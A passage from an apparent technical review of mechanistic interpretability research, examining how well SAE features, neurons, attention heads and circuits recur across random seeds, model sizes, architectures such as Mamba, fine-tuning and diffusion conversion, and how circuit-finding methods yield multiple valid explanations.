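McCann reconciles the two findings by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a rotation of the stream should turn both. An SAE with encoder E and decoder D reconstructs x as D ReLU(Ex), leaving out constant terms. For the rotated activation Rx, the equally good SAE has encoder ERᵀ and decoder RD:

(RD) ReLU(ERᵀRx) = R × D ReLU(Ex)

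So an SAE trained on the second seed should have rotated decoder directions. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best match for a randomly rotated direction would have a cosine of about 0.16, far below 0.91. The random rotation and the matching decoders therefore can't both be properties of the language models.

The match is also surprisingly good compared with what SAEs achieve on a single model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed of the SAE and kept the language model, the data and the order of the data fixed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both pointed to the same counterpart, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3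 8B shared 30%. (Their test is stricter than McCann's, and some types of SAE are more stable than the one they mainly used, so the percentages are not directly comparable.)

One possible explanation is that McCann's SAEs all started from the same weights. If many of their decoder directions barely moved in training, those directions would match across seeds regardless of what the language models had learned. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. The team started every SAE from the same seed, so positive results from matching features between those SAEs probably depend on that choice.

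*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested archetypal SAEs, a design that other researchers had promoted as more stable across seeds. The standard recipe gives every run the same starting decoder, so the distance between two runs is zero before training, and it was still zero afterward. When the runs started from different random decoders, archetypal SAEs were less stable than ordinary ones, with a final distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17.

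They also found that cosines between directions are misleadingly high if the activations lie far from zero. In Pythia-160m, the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. This effect probably can't explain the Pythia-70m match by itself, because it would raise cosines between the two seeds only if their mean activations pointed in a similar direction.

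Nobody has tested whether shared starting weights explain the match, though retraining the SAEs from different seeds would be an easy way to find out. For now, the failure of the copied SAE is the more trustworthy result, and matching decoder directions are poor evidence that labels will transfer.

### Differences that remain after rotation

McCann's experiments on the bracket-matching transformer suggest that models trained from different seeds differ by more than a rotation, although the paper's title implies that a rotation is the only difference. McCann trained five copies with the same input and output weights, then searched for the reordering, rotation and rescaling that would bring the other weights of one copy closest to those of another. The largest remaining error was 0.26 to 0.30, against a target of 0.001 that McCann had set in advance.

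McCann also used the effect of removing each of ten components in one copy to predict the effect of removing its counterpart in another. If the copies differed only in the order of their components and in their coordinates, the predictions would be almost perfect. The correlation was between 0.52 and 0.69. The search may have failed to find the best way to line the networks up, or the copies may divide the work differently. This is one of the few direct measurements of how well labels for a component's importance transfer between seeds, and the result is mediocre even for a network of about 104,000 parameters.

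Steering (adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour) also transferred badly. McCann derived three directions, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, from a Pythia model trained with one seed, and added them unchanged to models trained with other seeds. The directions changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, though a larger effect isn't necessarily an opposite one.

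In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists better steering after rotation as a prediction, not yet a result. McCann also writes that the rotation account would be false if, for some pair of models with over 10 billion parameters, the fitted rotation did not improve the SAE's reconstruction. This test is lenient because the rotation is fitted to align the two sets of activations, so it should usually help at least a little. Comparing individual features or components would be a stricter test and more informative about labels.

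### Features that depend on the SAE's seed

Suppose a researcher labels every feature of one SAE on Llama 3 8B, then trains another SAE on the same model with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose's results imply that only about 30% of the labeled features would have a clear counterpart in the second SAE. Researchers who compare SAE features between two language models therefore need this same-model baseline to avoid attributing differences between the SAEs to the models.

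Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on the same MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

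Larger SAEs shared fewer features across seeds, and longer training made SAEs more alike. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93% of features matched between seeds in an SAE with 15 features. Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being separate matrices that can rotate relative to each other. In *Aligned Training* (2026), they tied the two together and got SAEs that were more alike across seeds.

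### Neurons that recur

Comparing neurons doesn't require training an SAE, and neuron activations don't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in five GPT-2 models of the same size trained with different seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, searched all the neurons in each of the others for the one whose activity correlated with it most. This search could find a neuron's counterpart even if the neurons were in a different order.

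Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of its best match in models trained from other seeds. The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline, the best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across those models. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The figure was similar for Pythia-160M and a little over 4% for GPT-2 small. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but it would have to be very different for most neurons to count as universal.

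Neither symmetry explains why so few neurons match. The networks could still represent the same information in combinations of neurons, which this test would miss. But a predictor that labels neurons one at a time would find no counterpart for most of them in the other network.

The neurons that did recur usually had a clear meaning. Neurons for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet recurred, as did neurons that responded to a comma just before the current token or to the token's position in the text. Some broad patterns also held for all five seeds of GPT-2 medium. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons raised the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that suppressed such a group, lowering its probability, became much more common. A description like "the last layers contain many suppressing neurons" therefore transfers across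 seeds, although a list of those neurons would not.

### Attention heads across 26 architectures

Most circuit labels for language models concern attention heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how often similar heads appear in retrained models. They trained 24 small architectures with 2, 4 or 8 layers from 50 different seeds each, and two 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small from 5 seeds each, for a total of 1,210 models.

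They compared heads by their attention patterns. For every token in a prompt, the pattern gives the share of attention that the head pays to that token and each earlier one. To score a head, they took these steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of a head in the same layer of another run, and average this over 100 prompts.
2. Repeat for every head in that layer and keep the highest average.
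3. Average these best matches over all the other runs.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the final layer. Other architectures had similar dips, which were larger in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other run raised the scores only slightly. Middle-layer heads more often had their best match in a neighbouring layer, so the layer number in a label is also less reliable for them.

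Two heads that do different things can still have a similarity above zero, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the heads have a counterpart. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the first token agree on the first two tokens of any prompt and disagree on the rest. They agree because the first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is the first. Their similarity is 2/5 = 0.4 on a 5-token prompt and 2/10 = 0.2 on a 10-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and this effect may be part of the reason.

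Two other things can raise the scores of early and late layers. First, heads there resemble their neighbours, so a head has many near-matches, and several heads can be matched to the same one. Second, inactive heads often attend to the first token. Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head's output in GPT-2 medium is about 19 times smaller when it attends to that token than when it attends to others. Two heads that are usually inactive will therefore have similar attention patterns even if they do different jobs when active.

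Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones, relative to the pattern in earlier layers. This would make transfer harder, since the heads most worth labelling would be the hardest to find again in a model trained from a different seed. The finding is tentative because the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and in many of the models each one was computed from only eight heads.

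### What the symmetries leave unexplained

The dip in the middle layers is not a matter of coordinates. A head's attention depends on products of two vectors it reads from the stream, and a rotation cancels out of both:

(W_Q Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_Q x and (W_K Rᵀ)(Ry) = W_K y

Here W_Q and W_K are the head's read matrices, and x and y are the stream vectors at the two positions it compares. The rotated model therefore has exactly the same attention patterns. Reordering doesn't explain the dip either, because the score looks for the best match anywhere in the layer. If the retrained models differed only by these two symmetries, every head would score 1.0. (Bali and colleagues designed the score to allow for reordering; the rest of this argument is an inference from how attention works.)

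The models could still do the same work and share it out differently. Suppose a layer with two heads has to copy the words at positions p and q. In one model, head A puts all its attention on p and head B puts all of its attention on q. In another, both heads put half their attention on each position. If all the heads copy words in the same way, the two layers write the same total:

copy(p) + copy(q) = 2 × ½(copy(p) + copy(q))

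But the similarity between a head that attends only to p and one that splits its attention equally between p and q is 0.5/√0.5, or 0.71. In this invented case, heads can score about 0.70 even though the two layers compute the same thing. The label "this layer copies from p and q" would be true of both models, but "this head copies from p" would have no counterpart in the second.

Nobody knows how much of the measured dip comes from arrangements like this and how much comes from different algorithms. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns but did not trace circuits or transfer labels. One could group a layer's heads, test whether their combined output matches across runs, and measure how much of the difference disappears.

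Their finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads would fit the heads dividing the same work differently in each model, because the stream holds the sum of what the heads write. But they measured the stream with a different score from the heads, centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar each model's activations are for different pairs of inputs, and these similarities don't change when the stream rotates. A rotated copy would therefore get a perfect score, even though a monitor that reads a fixed direction would fail on it. The head and stream scores are also on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show how much more stable the stream is.

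Some evidence suggests that a model's overall organisation recurs across seeds even where individual heads differ. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a 3-million-parameter transformer with 16 heads. For each token in its context, they estimated how the model's prediction responds to small changes in each head's weights, which gives 16 numbers per token. They then mapped the tokens in two dimensions, placing those with similar numbers near each other. Word endings, numbers, spaces and repeated phrases occupied much the same regions in all four seeds. Earlier work on the same models had used such responses to identify the induction circuit's heads in every seed. Heads may therefore be better labelled by their response to particular kinds of text than by their position, at least in a model this small.

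### Weight decay and more stable heads

Bali and colleagues noticed that layers with larger query weights (the entries of W_Q) tended to have less stable heads. They therefore retrained the same architectures with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that uses weight decay to keep the weights small. The heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but only slightly more stable in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed.

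The fall to 0.70 was in a model trained with plain Adam. Developers commonly train language models with AdamW, so the result probably exaggerates how unstable the heads are in typical models of that size. However, deeper models had larger dips, and the deepest in the study had only 12 layers. The claim that circuit labels would transfer better between models trained with weight decay is still an inference, because nobody has copied the labels across and counted the errors.

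## Which circuits survive a change of size, architecture or training stage?

Models that differ only in their seed have the same number of layers and heads, so a label like "head 9.9" at least refers to something in each model. A smaller model may have no head 9.9, and some architectures have no attention heads. A label can apply across these changes only if it describes what a part does or how a computation proceeds. "Induction head" is the best-supported label of this kind.

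### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this together:

1. A previous token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
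2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a position that carries this information. It finds "sat" and copies it to the output.

Step 2 reads what step 1 wrote, so the circuit needs two layers, and transformers with a single layer don't form it.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit. Researchers can therefore look for induction heads in a new transformer by running this test on every head.

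Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form early in models of every size with more than one layer. At the same point, the models become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted by a matching amount. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

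Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational in large ones. They define induction heads by behaviour, partly because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse. A head that meets this definition in a large model probably uses the two-step mechanism, but its behaviour alone doesn't prove it.

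### Pythia circuits across training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether whole circuits also persist. They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI has published 154 checkpoints of each model. The four tasks tested indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and "greater-than", in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

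Individual heads changed function even within one training run. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which makes the model more likely to output the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 acquired more of it. The model's performance on the tasks didn't fall. A list of heads that is accurate for one checkpoint can therefore be inaccurate for a later checkpoint of the same model.

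To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out the finished model's indirect-object circuit and then measured three of its steps at earlier checkpoints. For each step, they divided the effect of knocking out the heads responsible by the effect of knocking out every head that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable while individual heads started and stopped contributing. The ratios were also high in the larger models, although their circuits use duplicate token heads, unlike the one in Pythia-160M.

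This is good evidence that a description of the algorithm transfers between checkpoints and sizes. It is weaker evidence that a trained predictor would transfer, because the researchers identified the heads afresh at every checkpoint. Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models (the correlation with model size was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task), so a predictor that had learned typical circuit sizes from small models might return too few components for large ones.

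Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and that all the Pythia models share an architecture and a training set-up. Later studies have varied both the architecture and the training set-up.

### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba is a state space model that reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size state at each one, instead of using attention heads. Each layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it.

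*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same dataset. The researchers trained SAEs on both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The correlations of these best matches averaged 0.74. Matching Pythia to a copy trained from another seed gave 0.76, and retraining the SAEs on the same Pythia model gave 0.81. By this measure, changing the architecture reduced feature similarity only slightly more than changing the seed.

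That result probably overstates the match with Mamba slightly, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12 and so twice as many candidate features. The near-perfect matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

Wang, Ge and colleagues traced Mamba's induction circuit by path patching. In "the cat sat on", a transformer records at "sat" that the previous word was "cat". Mamba's convolution merges "cat" and "sat" one position later, at "on". The researchers called this the "off-by-one" motif and concluded that both models implement the same algorithm, although they did not compare the circuits quantitatively.

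*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison more precise with small models trained on associative recall. The model reads pairs of keys and values, then has to give the value for one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the answer is 3. The researchers corrupted the first "C", removing the information the model needs, then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. The table gives the probability of the right answer in the widest models.

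| Intervention | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.3% |
| Key corrupted | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Key corrupted, then restored at the key (first "C") | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Key corrupted, then restored at the value ("3") | 100% | 5.4% |
| Key corrupted, then restored at the query (last "C") | 4.3% | 90.3% |

The transformer's first layer stores the link between key and value at the value's position, and its second layer looks up that link. Mamba's first layer already brings the information to the query. Within that layer, the convolution usually moves the key's information to the next key ("F" in this example), which is again one position later than in a transformer. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction within a single layer.

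The description "link each key to its value, then look the value up" fits both models. But a monitor that read the link at the value's position after the first layer would work on the transformer and almost certainly fail on Mamba. This is an inference from the table, as nobody has built such a monitor. The label "previous token head" doesn't apply to Mamba, which uses a convolution to carry information forward from the previous token.

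Architecture alone doesn't determine the mechanism. Without its convolutions, Mamba could not learn associative recall, but it could learn a harder task in which the distance between key and value varies. It then used two layers, as a transformer does. Arora and colleagues note that a one-layer transformer can learn induction with an added convolution over two tokens. The mechanism seems to depend on which parts are available to carry out each step.

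### Size and the timing of previous-token heads

Circuits in models of different sizes can agree in some respects and differ in others. Researchers can describe which respects using Trott's five "axes of correspondence", which are things Trott suggests two circuits might share. Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token, in 36 Pythia models: nine seeds at each of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

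| Axis | What two circuits would share | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What their parts do | Not tested |
| Developmental | When in training they appear | Very similar |
| Positional | Where in the network they are | Limited similarity |
| Relational | Which other parts they work with | Not tested |
| Configurational | Where they lie in weight or activation space | Not tested |

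For each head, Trott measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it, and tracked each model's highest score at 16 points in training. Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

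The location of the strongest heads was much less regular. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, they tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but relative depth predicted their location poorly.

Trott also correlated the models' curves over training. The average correlation was 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures are only limited evidence that the models develop alike, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. The models also learned from the same data, which may explain why their curves rise at similar times.

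Timing can support the claim that two heads are of the same kind, but it can't tell anyone where to find the head in a finished model. Trott didn't test whether the heads affect the models' predictions, and regards function as probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree to count as the same. (Whether researchers can learn a map from a small model's circuit to a large one's is a separate question.)

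### Different families of transformer

Transformers from different families may differ in training data, tokenizer and design. Tigges and colleagues found one case where the same type of attention head has opposite effects on a task in two families. Copy suppression heads lower the logit of a word that has already appeared in the text and that the model is about to repeat. In GPT-2 small, these heads are the negative name movers, which hurt performance on indirect object identification by lowering the logit of the correct name. In Pythia, they help by lowering the logit of the wrong name. The label "works against the right answer" is therefore false in Pythia, even though the heads suppress repeated words in both families.

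*Beyond Patching* (2026) uses gradients to find which tasks rely on similar computations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks fell into nearly the same groups in both models. For example, both models grouped two numerical-comparison tasks together, and likewise several versions of subject-verb agreement. But the components that serve many tasks were in early layers in GPT-2 and in middle to late layers in Pythia. The paper attributes this shift partly to differences in architecture and training data, and partly to noisier gradients in Pythia, so some of the shift may be a measurement artifact. A researcher who had studied only one of these models could reasonably expect the two numerical tasks to share computations in the other, but could not assume that those computations occur in the same layers.

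Circuits for tasks that combine several simpler operations may transfer worse. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examines three language models with about a billion parameters each. Induction and previous-token heads formed in all three within the first 2% of training, but the circuits for these combined tasks differed between architectures. So models can form the same basic heads but combine them differently.

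The paper warns that, if the same is true above 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, Claude or GPT-4. This extrapolates a long way from three small models, each studied at a single checkpoint. The paper suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead of porting individual circuits. For instance, mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, might all build such circuits on previous token heads.

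### Do similar activations mean similar circuits?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning questions, using CKA, the similarity measure that Bali and colleagues applied to the residual stream. They divided each model at its "decision point", the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Similarity between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process input should generalise across architectures, but findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't.

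The high score is weak evidence of shared circuits. The same researchers got 0.864 when they compared randomly initialized networks, and only 0.612 for trained ones in the same test. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* reports moderate similarity between architectures even when every model performs near chance, so that similarity can't come from a shared solution to the task.

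A low score doesn't prove that the computations differ either. Suppose two models represent the same features, and that these vary independently of each other. If feature i has size aᵢ in one model and bᵢ in the other, then

CKA = Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / (√Σ aᵢ⁴ × √Σ bᵢ⁴)

Suppose two models represent the same two features, with sizes 10 and 1 in one model and 1 and 10 in the other. CKA is then (100 + 100) / 10,001, or about 0.02, even though both models represent the same information. A later layer could undo the difference in scale, so the models need not be mechanistically distinct. The drop to 0.274 may also depend on how the layers are divided, since Usama and Chang report 0.917 for "deep layers" in another comparison.

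In another experiment, they came closer to testing whether a monitor transfers. They trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a different model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, so the models hardly used the little information that did transfer.

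### Fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so its head 9.9 is a modified version of the base model's head 9.9, and its residual stream starts out in the same coordinates. Fine-tuning is therefore the one kind of change that even a plain list of components has a good chance of surviving.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking, the ability to keep track of the properties of things mentioned in a text. The base model's circuit was still present in three fine-tuned models and did the same job, but those models also had additional components that worked in the same way. To find the source of the fine-tuned models' improvement, the researchers used cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. This method requires the models to have compatible coordinates, so it would probably fail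 between models trained from different seeds. The base model's labels stayed correct after fine-tuning, but someone relying on them alone would have missed the added components.

Edges between components seem less stable than the components themselves. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning added and removed edges mainly in the middle layers and added components mainly in the middle and later layers. The early layers barely changed. The circuits included only edges in the top 5% by score, so some edges may have dropped out because their score fell only slightly.

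### From next-token prediction to diffusion

Further training can also change how a model generates text. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. Converting an existing next-token model into a masked diffusion model takes less compute than training one from scratch. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two converted models with their originals, Dream with Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B.

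The researchers gave the models two tasks that a model can solve by reading from left to right (indirect object identification and greater-than) and two that depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a text. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 edges that mattered most according to EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier.

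They report the overlap between the lists as J, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both lists. If two lists of 1,000 edges share s of them, then J = s / (2,000 − s), so s = 2,000J / (1 + J). For indirect objects in the Qwen pair, J is 0.193, which gives 386 / 1.193, or about 324 shared edges. The table shows all their results converted this way. "Average layer" weights each layer by how much it matters to the task.

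| Task | Shared edges, Qwen to Dream | Average layer | Shared edges, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

These figures are close to a direct test of copying labels from one model to another. If someone had applied Qwen's list of the most important edges for Countdown to Dream, about 98% of the list would have been wrong. For indirect object identification, about two-thirds would have been wrong, but the remaining third was important. Removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%.

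The average layer of the important computation separates the two kinds of task better than edge overlap does. On the tasks that depend on the whole sequence, this computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs. But in the Qwen pair, semantic infilling kept more of its edges than indirect object identification did. Kong and colleagues tentatively suggest that a converted model keeps old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises where it needs information from both sides of a token.

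The lists contain only the highest-scoring edges, not complete circuits. The comparison also covers only problems that both models solved, which for Countdown was about a fifth of the total. The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the way the model generates text together, so it is unclear which of these caused the shift.

### A change of input

*What, Where, and How* (2026) tests two code models on the same two programming languages to separate the effect of the model from that of the language. Both models had circuits for the same concepts. The layers that process a concept, and the way its circuit builds up over those layers, differed between the models but stayed the same within each model when the language changed.

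A label for a concept's location might therefore carry over between programming languages within a model, but probably not to the other model. Two models are too few to tell whether this difference comes from the architecture, the training data or just the seed. The two programming languages are also fairly similar inputs, so the result may not extend to text and images.

### What survived each change

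In the table, "parts" means the individual components or edges that carry out the work.

| What changed | Algorithm | Location | Parts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (Tigges and colleagues) | Survived | Sometimes moved to other layers | Types of head survived, individual heads often didn't | Good for one task in one model family |
| Size (Tigges and colleagues; Trott) | Largely survived | Varied | Most types of head recurred | Moderate: one model family, up to 2.8 billion parameters |
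| Transformer to Mamba (Wang, Ge and colleagues; Arora and colleagues) | Induction survived | One layer instead of two, and one position later | A convolution replaced the previous token head | Good for small models on artificial tasks, limited for language models |
| Transformer family (*Beyond Patching*; *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*) | Differed for composed tasks | Shared components moved later | Basic heads recurred, but some had the opposite effect | Moderate: few models, all small |
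| Fine-tuning (*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*) | Survived | Survived | Survived, with additions | Moderate: one task, three fine-tuned models |
| Conversion to diffusion (Kong and colleagues) | Not directly tested | Moved much earlier on tasks that need the whole sequence | 2% to 45% of the top edges survived | Moderate: two pairs of models, four tasks |
| Programming language (*What, Where, and How*) | Survived in how circuits build up over layers | Survived | Not compared | Weak: two models, two languages |

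## How much of the mismatch comes from the circuit-finding method?

Kong and colleagues counted how many important edges two models had in common. That count depends both on how much the models differ and on how much the circuit-finding method's results vary between runs on the same model. If one model can yield two very different circuits for the same task, low overlap between models is only weak evidence that they compute differently. Researchers use the term non-identifiability when several circuits or explanations fit the same network equally well.

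### Six circuits in four neurons

An invented network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it has to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one input is 1. Each neuron turns negative values into zero. The output is half of neuron 1, minus neuron 2, plus half of neuron 3, plus half of neuron 4. An output above ¼ counts as "true".

| a, b | Neuron 1: a + b | Neuron 2: a + b − 1 | Neuron 3: a − b | Neuron 4: b − a | Output of 1 and 2 alone | Output of 3 and 4 alone | Full output |
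|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 form a perfect circuit, which computes "at least one input is 1, but not both". Neurons 3 and 4 form another, which computes "a without b, or b without a". The two circuits share no neurons, and both contribute whenever the answer is true. Four larger sets of neurons also give the right answer every time, so six of the 15 possible sets are perfect circuits.

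Researchers who agree on a circuit can still label its neurons differently. In the circuit with all four neurons, neuron 1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A researcher who sets the threshold between 0 and 1 will label it OR, and one who sets it between 1 and 2 will label it AND. Either label, together with the labels of the other three neurons, correctly determines the output.

### An exhaustive search

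In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in trained networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example computed XOR and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways.

The first method finds circuits before interpreting them. It runs every possible subnetwork on its own, keeps those that make no errors, and then lists every consistent way to read their neurons as logic gates. It found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each.

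The second route starts with a candidate algorithm and searches for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. For a match to count, changing a value in the algorithm had to affect the output in the same way as changing the matching activations in the network. Testing only two algorithms produced 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

Most of these explanations contradict each other, because they involve different algorithms or the same algorithm in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 by the algorithm-first route. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and the circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network.

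A language model is very different from a network with six hidden neurons. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also only three neurons wide. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of candidate circuits, at least up to four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) also trains small networks on Boolean tasks. It finds that networks trained on simpler tasks contain more redundant circuits, and that networks with wider hidden layers contain significantly more equivalent ones. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. If these patterns hold for transformers,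 circuits for simple benchmark tasks in wide models are among the least likely to be unique.

### Redundant routes and backups

Suppose a computation has ten steps and the model has two interchangeable edges for each. A minimal circuit needs one edge per step, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal circuits. Two circuits chosen at random will share about five edges and contain about 15 distinct edges in total. Their overlap J, the measure Kong and colleagues used, is then about 5/15, or 0.33, even though both circuits describe the same ten steps in the same model.

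The edges a circuit search keeps often depend on the order in which it tests them. ACDC removes edges one at a time. If either of two edges is enough on its own, it removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Backup heads, like those in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, do little until the main heads fail. A search that removes a main head first can therefore keep the backup and describe a route the intact model hardly uses.

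Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of the resulting indirect-object circuits, 174 appeared in all of them. Replacing the names in the prompts changed the circuits found by EAP, the gradient method.

They also searched for alternative circuits deliberately. They optimised a set of edges to do the task with all other edges set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that were both 100% accurate. They shared only 96 edges (Jaccard similarity 0.041), while two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

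Chen and colleagues conclude that many distinct mechanisms support the task at the same time, unlike backups, which only take over after damage. But their results suggest that the circuits have more in common than the overlap implies. The 11 shared edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, so a small common core accounts for much of the performance, while hundreds of other edges differ between circuits. The core is not strictly necessary, though, because when the researchers split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half that avoided the most important core edges.

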